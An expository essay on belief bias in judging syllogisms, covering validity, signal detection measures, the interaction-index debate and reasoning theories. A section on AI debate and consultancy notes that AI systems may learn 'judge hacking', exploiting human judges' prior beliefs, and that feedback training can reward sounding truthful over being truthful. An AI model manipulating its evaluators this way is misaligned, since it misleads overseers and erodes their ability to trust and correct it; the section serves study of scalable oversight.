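# Belief bias and motivated evaluation when people judge arguments

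## Judging an argument apart from its conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity or strength by whether its conclusion is believable. Psychologists study it mostly with syllogisms, short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. In a standard example, the premises are that all flowers have petals and that all roses have petals, and the conclusion is that all roses are flowers. Many people call this argument valid because they know that roses are flowers. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, credit the example to Markovits and Nantel and explain that the argument is invalid because its premises make the conclusion possible but not necessary.

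It helps to treat the premises as statements about groups. Flowers and roses both fall inside the group of things with petals, but two groups can fall inside a third without overlapping. If roses turned out to be a petalled fungus, both premises would still be true and the conclusion that roses are flowers would be false. One such possible case, however far-fetched, is enough to make an argument invalid.

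Changing the words makes the flaw easier to spot. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks*, an analysis of how autistic people reason, pairs a version of the roses argument (all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers) with one of the same structure about animals (all insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects). People endorse arguments with believable conclusions more often than structurally identical ones with unbelievable conclusions, and a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard made that comparison the usual laboratory test. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* describes arguments like the roses one as now "ubiquitous" in the field, and one comprehensive assessment of rational thinking includes them.

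### Validity, soundness and strength

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid even though its premises are false, because anyone who granted them would have to grant the conclusion. Most logicians hold that validity depends only on an argument's form, the pattern left when letters replace terms such as "toasters" and "gold".

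A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. The toaster argument is valid but unsound because it has a false premise. The roses argument is unsound because it is invalid. Sound arguments always have true conclusions, but unsound ones sometimes do too, so finding a flaw in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. A reader can reject the roses argument and still correctly believe that roses are flowers.

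Most arguments outside logic classes aren't meant to be valid. From the premises that most Greeks eat olives and that Socrates is a Greek, it follows only that Socrates probably eats olives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* explains that such an argument is usually called strong if its premises make the conclusion likely, and cogent if it is strong and its premises are true. Strength, unlike validity, comes in degrees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), a random sample of 3,200 ravens, all black, strongly supports the conclusion that all ravens are black. A sample of ten would support it less, and neither sample would make the argument valid, since the next raven could be white.

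Everyday arguments are often hard to classify as deductive or inductive, and textbooks disagree about how to draw the line. This matters less in an experiment on belief bias, because the experimenter can tell people which standard to apply. Whether an answer counts as a mistake then depends on how the question is worded.

When researchers ask about validity, they usually tell people to assume that all the premises are true and to say whether the conclusion necessarily follows, as in the procedure that *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes. Under that instruction, knowledge about roses is irrelevant. Soundness also requires the premises to be true, and people have to draw on what they already know to check that. The toaster argument is valid but unsound, so a reader who calls it a bad argument is right if they mean unsound and wrong if they mean invalid.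 Strength is how much the premises would support the conclusion if they were true. Sometimes people have to decide what is true rather than judge an argument. A juror, or a person choosing between two answers from a machine, does this using arguments as one source of evidence among several.

People asked whether a conclusion follows from its premises can end up answering an easier question, such as whether roses are in fact flowers. Clear instructions don't fully prevent this. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* reports experiments in which people explicitly told to judge by logic still endorsed arguments with believable conclusions more often than arguments with unbelievable ones.

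### Four effects that look alike

People confuse belief bias with three closely related concepts, both in everyday talk and in the research literature. An argument that coffee protects the heart can show how the four differ.

Suppose a reader has a vague impression that coffee is healthy, but doesn't drink it and doesn't care whether it is. If she accepts a poor argument for the claim because the conclusion sounds right, she is showing belief bias, which requires only an opinion. In the syllogism experiments, people are swayed by beliefs of no particular importance to them, such as the belief that roses are flowers, and Trippas and colleagues regard this as the experiments' notable feature.

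A second reader drinks six cups a day and wants to continue. If he judges the argument kindly for that reason, this is motivated evaluation, which means judging an argument more kindly or more harshly because of what one wants to be true. It often involves asymmetric scrutiny. He accepts an article in favour of coffee with little checking, but searches an article against it for flaws such as a small sample or a conflict of interest. Motivated evaluation can even favour a conclusion that the person doesn't believe. A heavy coffee drinker who suspects that coffee is bad for him may still be quick to accept an argument that it isn't.

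Confirmation bias, in the sense used here, affects the search for evidence, before any argument is evaluated. A third reader searches online for "benefits of coffee" and reads ten articles. She may judge every one of them fairly and still end up with a lopsided view, because she never looked for the other side. Teaching her to evaluate arguments better wouldn't help much. Many authors use the term more broadly, for almost any tendency to favour what one already thinks, so a study of "confirmation bias" may be about how people weigh evidence rather than how they search for it.

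A fourth reader defers to the source, accepting the argument because a cardiologist wrote it. PsyPost's *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, a news report on a study of everyday political arguments, lists the speaker's credibility and fit with prior beliefs as separate shortcuts. The two can conflict when a trusted expert argues for something the reader finds absurd. Deference is often sensible when the question is whether coffee protects the heart, but it doesn't help the reader judge whether the cardiologist's premises support her conclusion, since experts can argue badly for true claims.

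Outside the laboratory, these effects usually occur together. Someone who believes that a tax works probably also wants it to work, reads newspapers that support it and trusts the economists who defend it. The syllogism experiments remove most of these influences, and they have a clear standard of correctness, which political arguments lack. Trippas and colleagues call a good account of belief bias foundational, in a certain sense, for understanding motivated reasoning. That seems plausible if wishes affect judgement in the way that plain beliefs do, but experiments with syllogisms about roses can't establish this because they don't involve wishes.

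### Accepting more and distinguishing less

When someone accepts the roses argument and rejects the one about mice, their beliefs have affected their judgement. This could have happened in two quite different ways.

Psychologists who model these judgements suppose that each argument gives the reader an impression of its strength, which may not match the support its premises really give. Valid arguments tend to make a stronger impression than invalid ones, but some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The reader says "valid" whenever the impression passes a threshold, called the response criterion. Discriminability is how well a person tells valid arguments from invalid ones, apart from any general readiness to say "valid".

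Belief might move the threshold for accepting an argument. Imagine a reader who judges 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and endorses 50 of the valid ones and 15 of the invalid ones. Given the same number of arguments with believable conclusions, she endorses 85 of the valid ones and 50 of the invalid ones. She is far more lenient when the conclusions are believable, but she distinguishes valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases.

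Belief might instead damage the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Suppose another reader also starts by endorsing 50 valid and 15 invalid arguments. When the conclusions are believable, he endorses 35 valid and 30 invalid. He still says "valid" 65 times in 200, so he hasn't become more lenient, but he now barely distinguishes the valid arguments from the invalid ones. Perhaps a familiar conclusion leads him to stop reasoning early, or to check only whether the premises fit it.

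The numbers are invented, and belief could affect the same person in both ways. I distinguish the two effects because they call for different remedies. A reader who lowers her threshold for agreeable conclusions can already tell good arguments from bad ones, and it might be enough to get her to demand as much of arguments she agrees with as of those she doesn't. The same advice would do little for a reader who can't tell good arguments from bad ones. If he becomes stricter, he will accept fewer bad arguments but also reject more good ones. He needs practice in logic, more time, or somebody to point out the step that doesn't follow.

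### Why people judge arguments made by machines

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their output, which works only if people can tell good output from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes three kinds of task, in increasing order of difficulty: those a person can demonstrate; those a person can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip; and those so complicated that a person can't tell whether the result is right even after seeing it explained. For the last kind, the person needs help, most readily available from another AI system, or the same one, giving reasons for and against an answer. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people check AI systems that know more or can do more than they do. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the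 aim as helping a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model. Several of these methods end with a person reading machine-written arguments and deciding whether to believe them.

Irving and his co-authors proposed AI debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In their version, both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and the systems learn by playing against each other. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only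 two weeks. Because the human's opinion may flip at every step, the debate continues until one side has nothing left that it expects to change the human's mind, even if the human already feels sure.

The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Belief bias adds a complication, because a refutation has to persuade the particular person who is judging, and that person may have believed the lie before the debate began. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, point to a related danger under the name "judge hacking": AI systems may learn to exploit the judge's prior beliefs and biases. A debate could then produce a harmful reversal, a judge's change from a correct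 answer to a wrong one after hearing arguments. (A different family of methods also goes by the name of debate. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, those have several AI systems discuss a question and take a majority vote, with no separate judge to persuade.)

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a judge decides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and let the judge question it. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a system to produce outputs people score highly. If those people can't tell true outputs from false ones, the system learns to sound truthful. A judge who knows that the consultant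 is wrong half the time also has no reason to defer to it, because its recommendation alone is no evidence that an answer is correct.

In both procedures the judge has to decide which answer is correct, not whether an argument is valid, so prior belief isn't automatically out of place as it is in the roses example. But it can still do harm, and putting two arguments side by side doesn't remove the problem of the shifting threshold. Because the answers conflict, a judge with an opinion on the matter will find one believable and the other not, and may hold the two sides to different standards.

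Whether an experiment can detect belief bias depends on its questions. Michael and colleagues asked about science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read, so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Those debates test whether people can follow a dispute between better-informed parties, with almost no belief bias. Carro and colleagues instead chose little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners, recorded what each judge believed beforehand, and arranged that about half began with the wrong general belief.

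## How belief bias is measured in syllogisms

To separate the influence of belief from that of logic, an experimenter needs valid and invalid arguments with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, built all four kinds from the same few terms. For example, the premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones can't be addictive. That conclusion is valid but hard to believe. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" is easy to believe but doesn't follow, since the premises could still be true if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

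Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises makes the believable conclusion valid and the unbelievable one invalid. Each conclusion therefore appears both with premises that support it and with premises that don't, so any difference in how often people accept it must come from the logic.

In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates judged one argument of each kind, each on a different topic, such as police dogs or smoking. Each argument appeared in a passage of about 80 words, written like a news article. The students had the usual instructions to judge only validity, and answered "yes" or "no". The table gives the endorsement rates (the share of responses that call an argument valid) for this experiment and the next two.

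| Type of argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Some earlier researchers had suspected that people were misreading the premises rather than following their beliefs, for instance by taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are A. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises of the form "no A are B" and "some A are B", which mean the same when reversed. They also ended every argument with a "some ... are not" conclusion, so that nobody could identify the valid arguments from the wording of the conclusion alone. In the second experiment, one group saw the premises without a passage, and belief affected them much as it affected the others. In the third,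 the instructions told people to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, but they still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

### The interaction index

The logic effect is the average endorsement rate for valid arguments minus the average for invalid ones. In Experiment 1, it is 69% − 50%, or 19 percentage points. The belief effect is the average rate for believable conclusions minus the average for unbelievable ones. It is 92% − 27%, or 65 points, which is more than three times the logic effect.

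Psychologists have argued mostly about the interaction between the two. To calculate it, they take the gap between valid and invalid arguments when conclusions are believable, and subtract the same gap when conclusions are unbelievable:

(.92 − .92) − (.46 − .08) = −.38

This number is called the interaction index. It was −.29 in Experiment 2 and −.23 in Experiment 3, where it fell just short of statistical significance. Some authors subtract in the opposite order and report the index as positive.

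At face value, an index of −.38 means that the students couldn't tell valid arguments from invalid ones at all when they believed the conclusion, but could to some extent when they didn't. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe the pattern as a larger effect of logic on unbelievable conclusions. Any theory of belief bias then had to explain this result, and several did so by supposing that people reason more carefully about conclusions they don't believe. On that view, belief changes both how well people tell good arguments from bad ones and their threshold for accepting an argument.

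But this reading assumes that when a reader becomes more willing to say "valid" without getting better or worse at logic, her endorsement rates for valid and invalid arguments rise by the same number of points. The lenient reader in the introductory example fits this assumption, going from 50% and 15% to 85% and 50%. However, a reader who already accepts 92% of valid arguments can add at most 8 points there, while she may still have many more invalid arguments to accept. If greater leniency raises her acceptance of invalid arguments by more than 8 points, the gap between the two rates shrinks, and the index falls even though her ability hasn't changed.

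The assumption is called linear because it predicts a straight line on a graph. If you plot the endorsement rate for valid arguments against the rate for invalid ones, readers who differ only in leniency should fall on a line with a slope of 1. The line or curve that connects points of equal ability is called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Researchers had used the index for years before many of them asked whether the ROCs for syllogisms are in fact straight.

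The believability of the 1983 conclusions is another reason for caution. On a seven-point scale, a separate group rated the "true" conclusions close to the top, but the "false" ones on average only about a point below the middle. Belief may therefore have pushed people more strongly towards accepting believable conclusions than towards rejecting unbelievable ones. Evans and colleagues gave this as one of three possible explanations of the interaction.

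### Separating ability from leniency

The idea of impressions of strength and a threshold comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research and offers a way to estimate ability and leniency separately. In the simplest version of the model, the impressions left by valid arguments form one bell curve and those left by invalid arguments form another, with the same spread. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the point midway between the centres. A negative c means that the reader accepts arguments readily, and a positive c means that she is strict. The two endorsement rates are then:

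P("valid" | valid) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P("valid" | invalid) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

Suppose a reader's d′ is 1 for all conclusions, but her criterion is −1 for believable conclusions and 0 for unbelievable ones. When the conclusion is believable, she endorses 93% of valid arguments (Φ(1.5)) and 69% of invalid ones (Φ(0.5)). When it is unbelievable, she endorses 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones. The gap between valid and invalid arguments is 24 points for believable conclusions and 38 for unbelievable ones, so the interaction index is about −.14. A researcher who treated the index as a measure of reasoning would conclude that she reasons worse about believable conclusions, although only her criterion differs. Testing more people like her would make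 the −.14 more precise without correcting the mistake.

The lenient reader from the introductory example has an index of zero and a d′ of 1.04 in both conditions. The index is accurate for her because her two criteria, 0.52 and −0.52, are equally far from the midpoint. For a given d′, the gap between the endorsement rates for valid and invalid syllogisms is widest when the criterion is at the midpoint and narrows as the criterion moves away from it. The index can therefore be negative whenever belief puts people's criterion further from the midpoint for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones.

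The formulas also work backwards. If z is the inverse of Φ, H the endorsement rate for valid arguments and F the rate for invalid ones, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For the second 1983 experiment, which had the most participants, a simple signal detection model gives a d′ of 0.67 and a criterion of −0.75 for believable conclusions, and a d′ of 1.43 and a criterion of 0.41 for unbelievable ones. The criterion differed greatly between the two, but d′ was also more than twice as high for unbelievable conclusions. If d′ had been 1.05 in both conditions, about halfway between the two estimates, the same criteria would have produced an interaction index of about −.06 rather than −.29. So the 1983 interaction remains, at least under this simple model.

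The simple version may be wrong, however. If the impressions left by valid arguments varied about twice as much as those left by invalid ones, a shift in the threshold alone could reproduce all four percentages from that experiment exactly. A model with four adjustable quantities can easily fit four numbers, so this fit isn't evidence that the impressions do vary that much. But it means nobody can tell from the four percentages whether belief affected ability, so researchers needed a different kind of data.

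### The dispute over the threshold

Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000) were early critics of the index. In their model, as Trippas and colleagues describe it, a person either detects whether an argument is valid and answers correctly, or fails to detect it and guesses. The model doesn't include gradual impressions of strength. Belief might affect how often people detect whether an argument is valid, or only how they guess.

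The index can mislead even if belief affects only people's guesses. Suppose someone recognizes 40% of valid arguments as valid and 20% of invalid ones as invalid. If they guess "valid" half the time when unsure, they endorse 70% of the valid arguments and 40% of the invalid ones. If a believable conclusion makes them guess "valid" nine times in ten, they endorse 94% of the valid arguments and 72% of the invalid ones. The index is −.08, although they recognize as many arguments correctly as before. Klauer and his co-authors therefore rejected the usual analysis, but their own results still suggested that belief affects people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments.

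Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) disagreed. They asked people to rate their confidence in each answer, which turns "valid" or "invalid" into a six-point scale. An analyst can first count only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances, as though the person were very strict, then add the less confident answers one level at a time. Each step produces another pair of endorsement rates, and these pairs form an ROC. The analyst can also use them to check whether the two bell curves have the same spread.

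Trippas (2013) recounts Dube and colleagues' findings in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, a doctoral thesis on the dispute. The conventional analysis of their data showed the familiar interaction. But the ROCs were curved, and the one for unbelievable conclusions was no closer than the one for believable conclusions to the corner of the graph representing perfect performance. Requiring their model to use the same discriminability for both kinds of conclusion didn't worsen its fit to the data, but requiring it to use the same thresholds did. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief bias is purely response bias, a shift in the threshold, and that the interaction most theories of belief bias had tried to explain is a statistical artefact.

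Klauer and Kellen (2011) then fitted a detect-or-guess model to the same data. It fitted better than the signal detection model, and in it belief did affect accuracy. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2011) replied with simulations in which the detect-or-guess model was more flexible, meaning that it could fit a wider range of results whether or not it was true. They argued that this flexibility explained its better fit, and they kept to their conclusion. Whether belief appeared to affect accuracy depended heavily on the choice of model, and both sides had fairly little data.

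### Choosing between two arguments

One way to avoid this problem is to show people two arguments with equally believable conclusions, tell them that exactly one is valid, and ask them to choose it. Being more lenient towards believable conclusions doesn't help them choose. In the simple signal detection model, someone with a d′ of 1 will choose correctly 76% of the time wherever their threshold is. If people choose more accurately when both conclusions are unbelievable than when both are believable, belief must be affecting their ability to distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

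*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Verde and Handley, 2014) reports five experiments of this type. In the first two, people saw both syllogisms at once, and belief had no effect. The 2013 thesis describes similar experiments in more detail. (The "motivated reasoning" in its title means better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions, and doesn't involve wishes.) People chose correctly in 69% of the believable pairs and 71% of the unbelievable ones in the thesis's first experiment, and in 67% and 69% in its second. The analyses included only 20 and 30 people, too few to rule out a modest difference.

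More surprisingly, the shift in the threshold disappeared too. Trippas included pairs in which one conclusion was believable and the other wasn't. A person who always chose the believable conclusion would be right whenever it belonged to the valid argument and wrong whenever it belonged to the invalid one. People chose correctly 67% of the time on both kinds of pair. A third experiment left out the pairs with equally believable conclusions, in case they had discouraged people from relying on belief, and gave much the same result.

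Trippas suspected that showing the arguments side by side had changed the task. The two syllogisms in a pair often differed only in the order of a few words, which may have drawn attention to their structure and away from their conclusions. So he ran a fourth experiment in which people saw both conclusions at the start but could look at only one set of premises at a time. Belief now affected accuracy, with people choosing correctly in 77% of the unbelievable pairs and 72% of the believable ones. In the mixed pairs, they were right 77% of the time when the valid argument had the believable conclusion and 73% when the invalid one did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

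This is the opposite of what Dube and colleagues predicted, since accuracy changed but there was no clear sign of a bias towards believable conclusions. The evidence from that one experiment is thin, because the five-point difference among 52 people only just reached statistical significance (p = .048). The difference looks more credible alongside the 2014 article, in which it appeared with the one-at-a-time display and again in two further experiments, where it depended on people's cognitive ability and their inclination to think analytically.

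### Pooling the evidence

A 2018 meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues combined 22 sets of confidence ratings from 993 people. It used each person's individual answers rather than the published averages that most meta-analyses combine. Its statistical model allowed for differences among people, among syllogisms and among studies.

Averaging across people can distort discriminability even when everyone fits the simple model perfectly. For example, two people could both have a d′ of 1 but different criteria. The strict one, with a criterion of 1, endorses 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones. The lenient one, with a criterion of −0.5, endorses 84% and 50%. Their average rates are about 57% and 28%, which correspond to a d′ of only 0.76. If people's criteria varied more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, averaging would make people look worse at reasoning about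 believable conclusions even if they weren't. The 1983 percentages are averages of this kind, and the first two experiments collected only one answer per person for each type of argument, which is too few to estimate each person's d′ and criterion.

For the main comparison, Trippas and colleagues used d_a, a version of d′ that allows the two bell curves to have different spreads:

d_a = √2 × (μ_V − μ_I) / √(σ_V² + σ_I²)

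Here μ_V and σ_V are the mean and standard deviation of the impressions left by valid arguments, and μ_I and σ_I are those for invalid ones. When the two standard deviations are equal, d_a equals d′.

They estimated d_a at 0.62 for believable conclusions (95% interval 0.46 to 0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52 to 0.83). A Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, was about 7 in favour of the two being practically identical. Across all 22 studies, belief had little or no effect on how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments, much as Dube and colleagues had claimed, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a small difference.

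The meta-analysis contradicted Dube and colleagues' finding that the equal-spread model failed, though. Trippas and colleagues estimated the ratio of the two curves' spreads at 1.06 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones, close enough to 1 for the equal-spread model to be adequate. When they deliberately ignored the differences between people, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21, clearly above 1. The earlier evidence of unequal spreads therefore probably came from averaging across people.

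An experiment without confidence ratings tested whether the spreads are equal. If they are, finding the one valid syllogism among invalid ones should be exactly as hard as finding the one invalid syllogism among valid ones. In this online experiment, planned for 125 people, participants found the valid argument 64%, 43% and 38% of the time when there were two, three and four to choose from. They found the invalid one 60%, 43% and 34% of the time. The small differences were compatible with no real difference.

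Researchers can therefore reanalyse older experiments that recorded only "valid" or "invalid", provided they still have each person's answers and allow for differences between people and syllogisms. They can still test whether belief and validity interact, but they have to use the d′ scale rather than raw percentages.

People can differ from one another even when their average is close to zero. For one of the 22 studies, Trippas and colleagues also had 182 participants' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and participants have to work out how many days 5 workers need to make 5 widgets. Many people say 5, but the answer is 100, because each worker takes 100 days to make one widget. The researchers compared the 111 people who solved at least one problem with the 71 who solved none.

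| Group | d′, believable conclusions | d′, unbelievable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one problem | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Solved none | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The more reflective group distinguished valid from invalid arguments better when they didn't believe the conclusions, as the traditional theories predict. The other group showed little difference, and if anything did better when they believed the conclusions. People with a d′ of about 0.5 can barely tell valid arguments from invalid ones, so belief can't make them much worse at it.

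Trippas and colleagues suggest that opposite effects in different groups could cancel out and leave an average of zero. That can't have happened in this study, because the two groups' differences, 0.47 and 0.06, were in the same direction. The near-zero average across the 22 studies probably also reflects samples in which fewer people reasoned like the first group, or in which the effect was weaker. The study also divided people crudely, counting anyone with at least one correct answer as reflective. But together with the later forced-choice experiments, the study gives some reason to think that belief affects the accuracy of good reasoners, even though it doesn't affect everyone's.

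### Lower standards or stronger impressions

Even if discriminability stays the same, belief could make people readier to accept an argument in two ways. They might set a lower threshold for arguments with believable conclusions, or those arguments, valid and invalid alike, might seem stronger to them. These two effects are indistinguishable in the ordinary signal detection model. If belief adds k to the perceived strength of each of these arguments, the endorsement rate for valid ones becomes Φ(d′/2 + k − c), which is the same rate that lowering the threshold c by k would produce. The same is true for invalid arguments.

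In their 2018 meta-analysis, Trippas and colleagues fixed the outermost thresholds on the confidence scale at 0 and 1 for convenience and let the bell curves move. They estimated that valid arguments have an average strength of 0.79 when the conclusion is unbelievable and 1.05 when it is believable, while the averages for invalid arguments are 0.32 and 0.62. The choice of what to fix can be arbitrary, because the same data would have appeared as a drop in the thresholds if they had fixed the curves instead.

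In *Belief bias is response bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) tried to separate the two explanations by changing which arguments each person judged. In their first experiment, the same people judged believable and unbelievable arguments. In the second, one group judged only believable arguments and another only unbelievable ones. Stephens and colleagues argue that the threshold should still differ between the groups if people apply lower standards to believable conclusions, but not if believable arguments merely seem stronger. This is presumably because people set their threshold by the arguments they see, so if all of those seem stronger, the threshold rises to match.

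In both experiments they found that the threshold shifted but discriminability did not change. They concluded that people need less evidence to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, a conference paper that uses the same approach, reports equivalent effects whether the same people judged both kinds of argument or different groups judged each kind. These results favour the explanation that people lower their standards for believable conclusions over the explanation that believable arguments seem stronger to them, but only if people adjust their threshold to the arguments they are shown. Someone with a fixed idea of how convincing a valid argument should be would accept more of the believable arguments under either explanation.

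Both sides of the dispute now accept that the raw interaction index can't show whether belief affects reasoning ability, and both find that people accept believable conclusions more readily. In the best pooled evidence, the average effect on discriminability is close to zero. It is still unclear how far that average holds for people who reason well, and for other kinds of argument. In the meta-analysis, 21 of the 22 studies drew on only 16 of the 512 possible forms of syllogism, and most of those 16 are hard enough that people make many errors. The equal-spread model did not hold in the one study that used simpler syllogisms, where people were nearly always right.

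## What people do when belief and logic conflict

Quite different ways of thinking could produce the same endorsement rates. Psychologists have proposed several, which are easiest to compare by following one reader through two of the 1983 arguments. In the first, no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. In the second, no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, so some cigarettes are not addictive. Both arguments are invalid and have the same structure, but people in the 1983 experiments accepted arguments like the first far more often than ones like the second.

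### Ways of reaching the two answers

Evans and colleagues proposed an account called selective scrutiny, in which the reader starts with the conclusion. If she believes it, as with "some addictive things are not cigarettes", she says "valid" and barely looks at the premises. If she doesn't believe it, as with "some cigarettes are not addictive", she works through the premises, notices that they could hold even if every cigarette were addictive, and says "invalid". On this account, validity should not affect people's answers when they believe the conclusion. It had no effect in the first 1983 experiment, but in the other two, people accepted believable conclusions 20 and 24 points more often when the argument was valid, so at least some people were reasoning about conclusions they already believed.

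The same paper contains a second account, misinterpreted necessity, in which people reason first and go by belief only when reasoning leaves them without an answer. This happens when they find that a conclusion could be true but doesn't have to be, and don't realize that this makes the argument invalid. If this account is right, belief should have no effect on valid arguments, because their conclusions follow necessarily from the premises. But in all three experiments, people accepted valid arguments far less often when the conclusion was unbelievable. Quayle and Ball's metacognitive uncertainty theory is similar, but in it people fall back on belief because the problem has overloaded their working memory, the limited store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about.

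According to mental-model theory, people reason by imagining a scene in which the premises are true, and they look for a counterexample only when they don't believe the conclusion. For the first argument, the reader might imagine a few cheap cigarettes that aren't addictive and a few expensive drugs that are. Some addictive things in this scene aren't cigarettes, which she already believes, so she stops and accepts the argument. For the second, she might imagine some cheap addictive sweets and some expensive cigarettes that aren't addictive. The conclusion is true in this scene too, but she doesn't believe it, so she tries another scene, in which all the cigarettes are addictive. The premises still hold but the conclusion is now false, so she rejects the argument.

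In selective processing theory, by contrast, the reader does about as much work for each argument, which matters for the timing experiments. By default, she accepts what she believes and rejects what she doesn't. If she reasons at all, she tries to build only one scene, and her belief determines which kind. For the first argument, she looks for a scene in which the premises and the conclusion are all true, and finds one. For the second, she looks for a scene in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and finds that. The theory is based partly on experiments by Evans, Handley and Harper in *Necessity, possibility and belief* (2001), which asked people whether conclusions were possible as well as whether they were necessary.

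Finally, the reader might consult her beliefs and work through the logic at the same time, as in Steven Sloman's parallel-process theory. The two processes lead to the same answer for the second argument but to different answers for the first, where she has to choose between them.

| Account | What belief affects | Where the extra time should go |
|---|---|---|
| Selective scrutiny | Whether people reason at all | Premises of arguments with unbelievable conclusions |
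| Misinterpreted necessity | The answer, when the premises don't settle it | Invalid arguments, believable or not |
| Mental models | Whether people look for a counterexample | Premises, after reading an unbelievable conclusion |
| Selective processing | The default answer, and which kind of scene people look for | No extra time for unbelievable conclusions |
| Parallel processes | One of two competing answers | Arguments on which belief and logic disagree |

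### Changing the syllogisms

In the two cigarette arguments, the premises allow the conclusion but don't guarantee it. Newstead and colleagues used syllogisms whose conclusions, given the premises, either had to be true or couldn't be. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, then it can't be true that all cigarettes are addictive. Someone who accepts believable conclusions without checking them would still accept this one. Selective scrutiny therefore predicts that validity will still matter less for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, but in two experiments that difference disappeared.

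Misinterpreted necessity predicts this, but so does mental-model theory, because a single scene is enough to show that such a conclusion is false. Newstead and colleagues ran three more experiments to choose between the two explanations, and favoured mental models. They concluded that people who find a believable conclusion true in their first scene don't construct others.

Misunderstanding of the word "necessarily" does not seem to fully explain belief bias. Newstead and colleagues had some success reducing the bias with fuller instructions, but *Debiasing by instruction* reports that it persisted when instructions stressed logical necessity, even in an exact replication of their procedure. Mental-model theory also has trouble explaining some results. It predicts that belief should have no effect when a single mental model is enough to settle a syllogism, but Oakhill, Johnson-Laird and Garnham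 found an effect with such syllogisms in 1989. To explain it, they had to add a filter that screens out unbelievable conclusions at the end of the reasoning process. *The Effects of Belief and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Ball and Quayle, 1999) calls this kind of addition ad hoc.

### Watching people reason

Evans and colleagues asked participants to think aloud. Some people mentioned only the conclusion, some started with the premises and moved to the conclusion, and others did the reverse. Belief bias was strongest among responses that mentioned only the conclusion and weakest among those that started with the premises. This fits the idea that some people skip the reasoning. But people may stop talking when a problem gets hard, so those who didn't mention the premises may still have considered them.

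Ball and Quayle therefore tracked the eyes of 20 students. If mental-model theory is right, people should look longer at the premises after reading an unbelievable conclusion, because that is when they start looking for counterexamples. The experiment gave this prediction little support. People instead looked longer when the conclusion was invalid, which Ball and Quayle had a reason to expect. Suppose that some artists are beekeepers and no beekeepers are carpenters. It follows that some artists are not carpenters, because the artists who keep bees can't be carpenters, whoever else a reader imagines in the scene. The invalid conclusion that some carpenters are not artists may also be true in the first scene she imagines. To find out that it doesn't follow, she has to imagine a second scene in which every carpenter is an artist.

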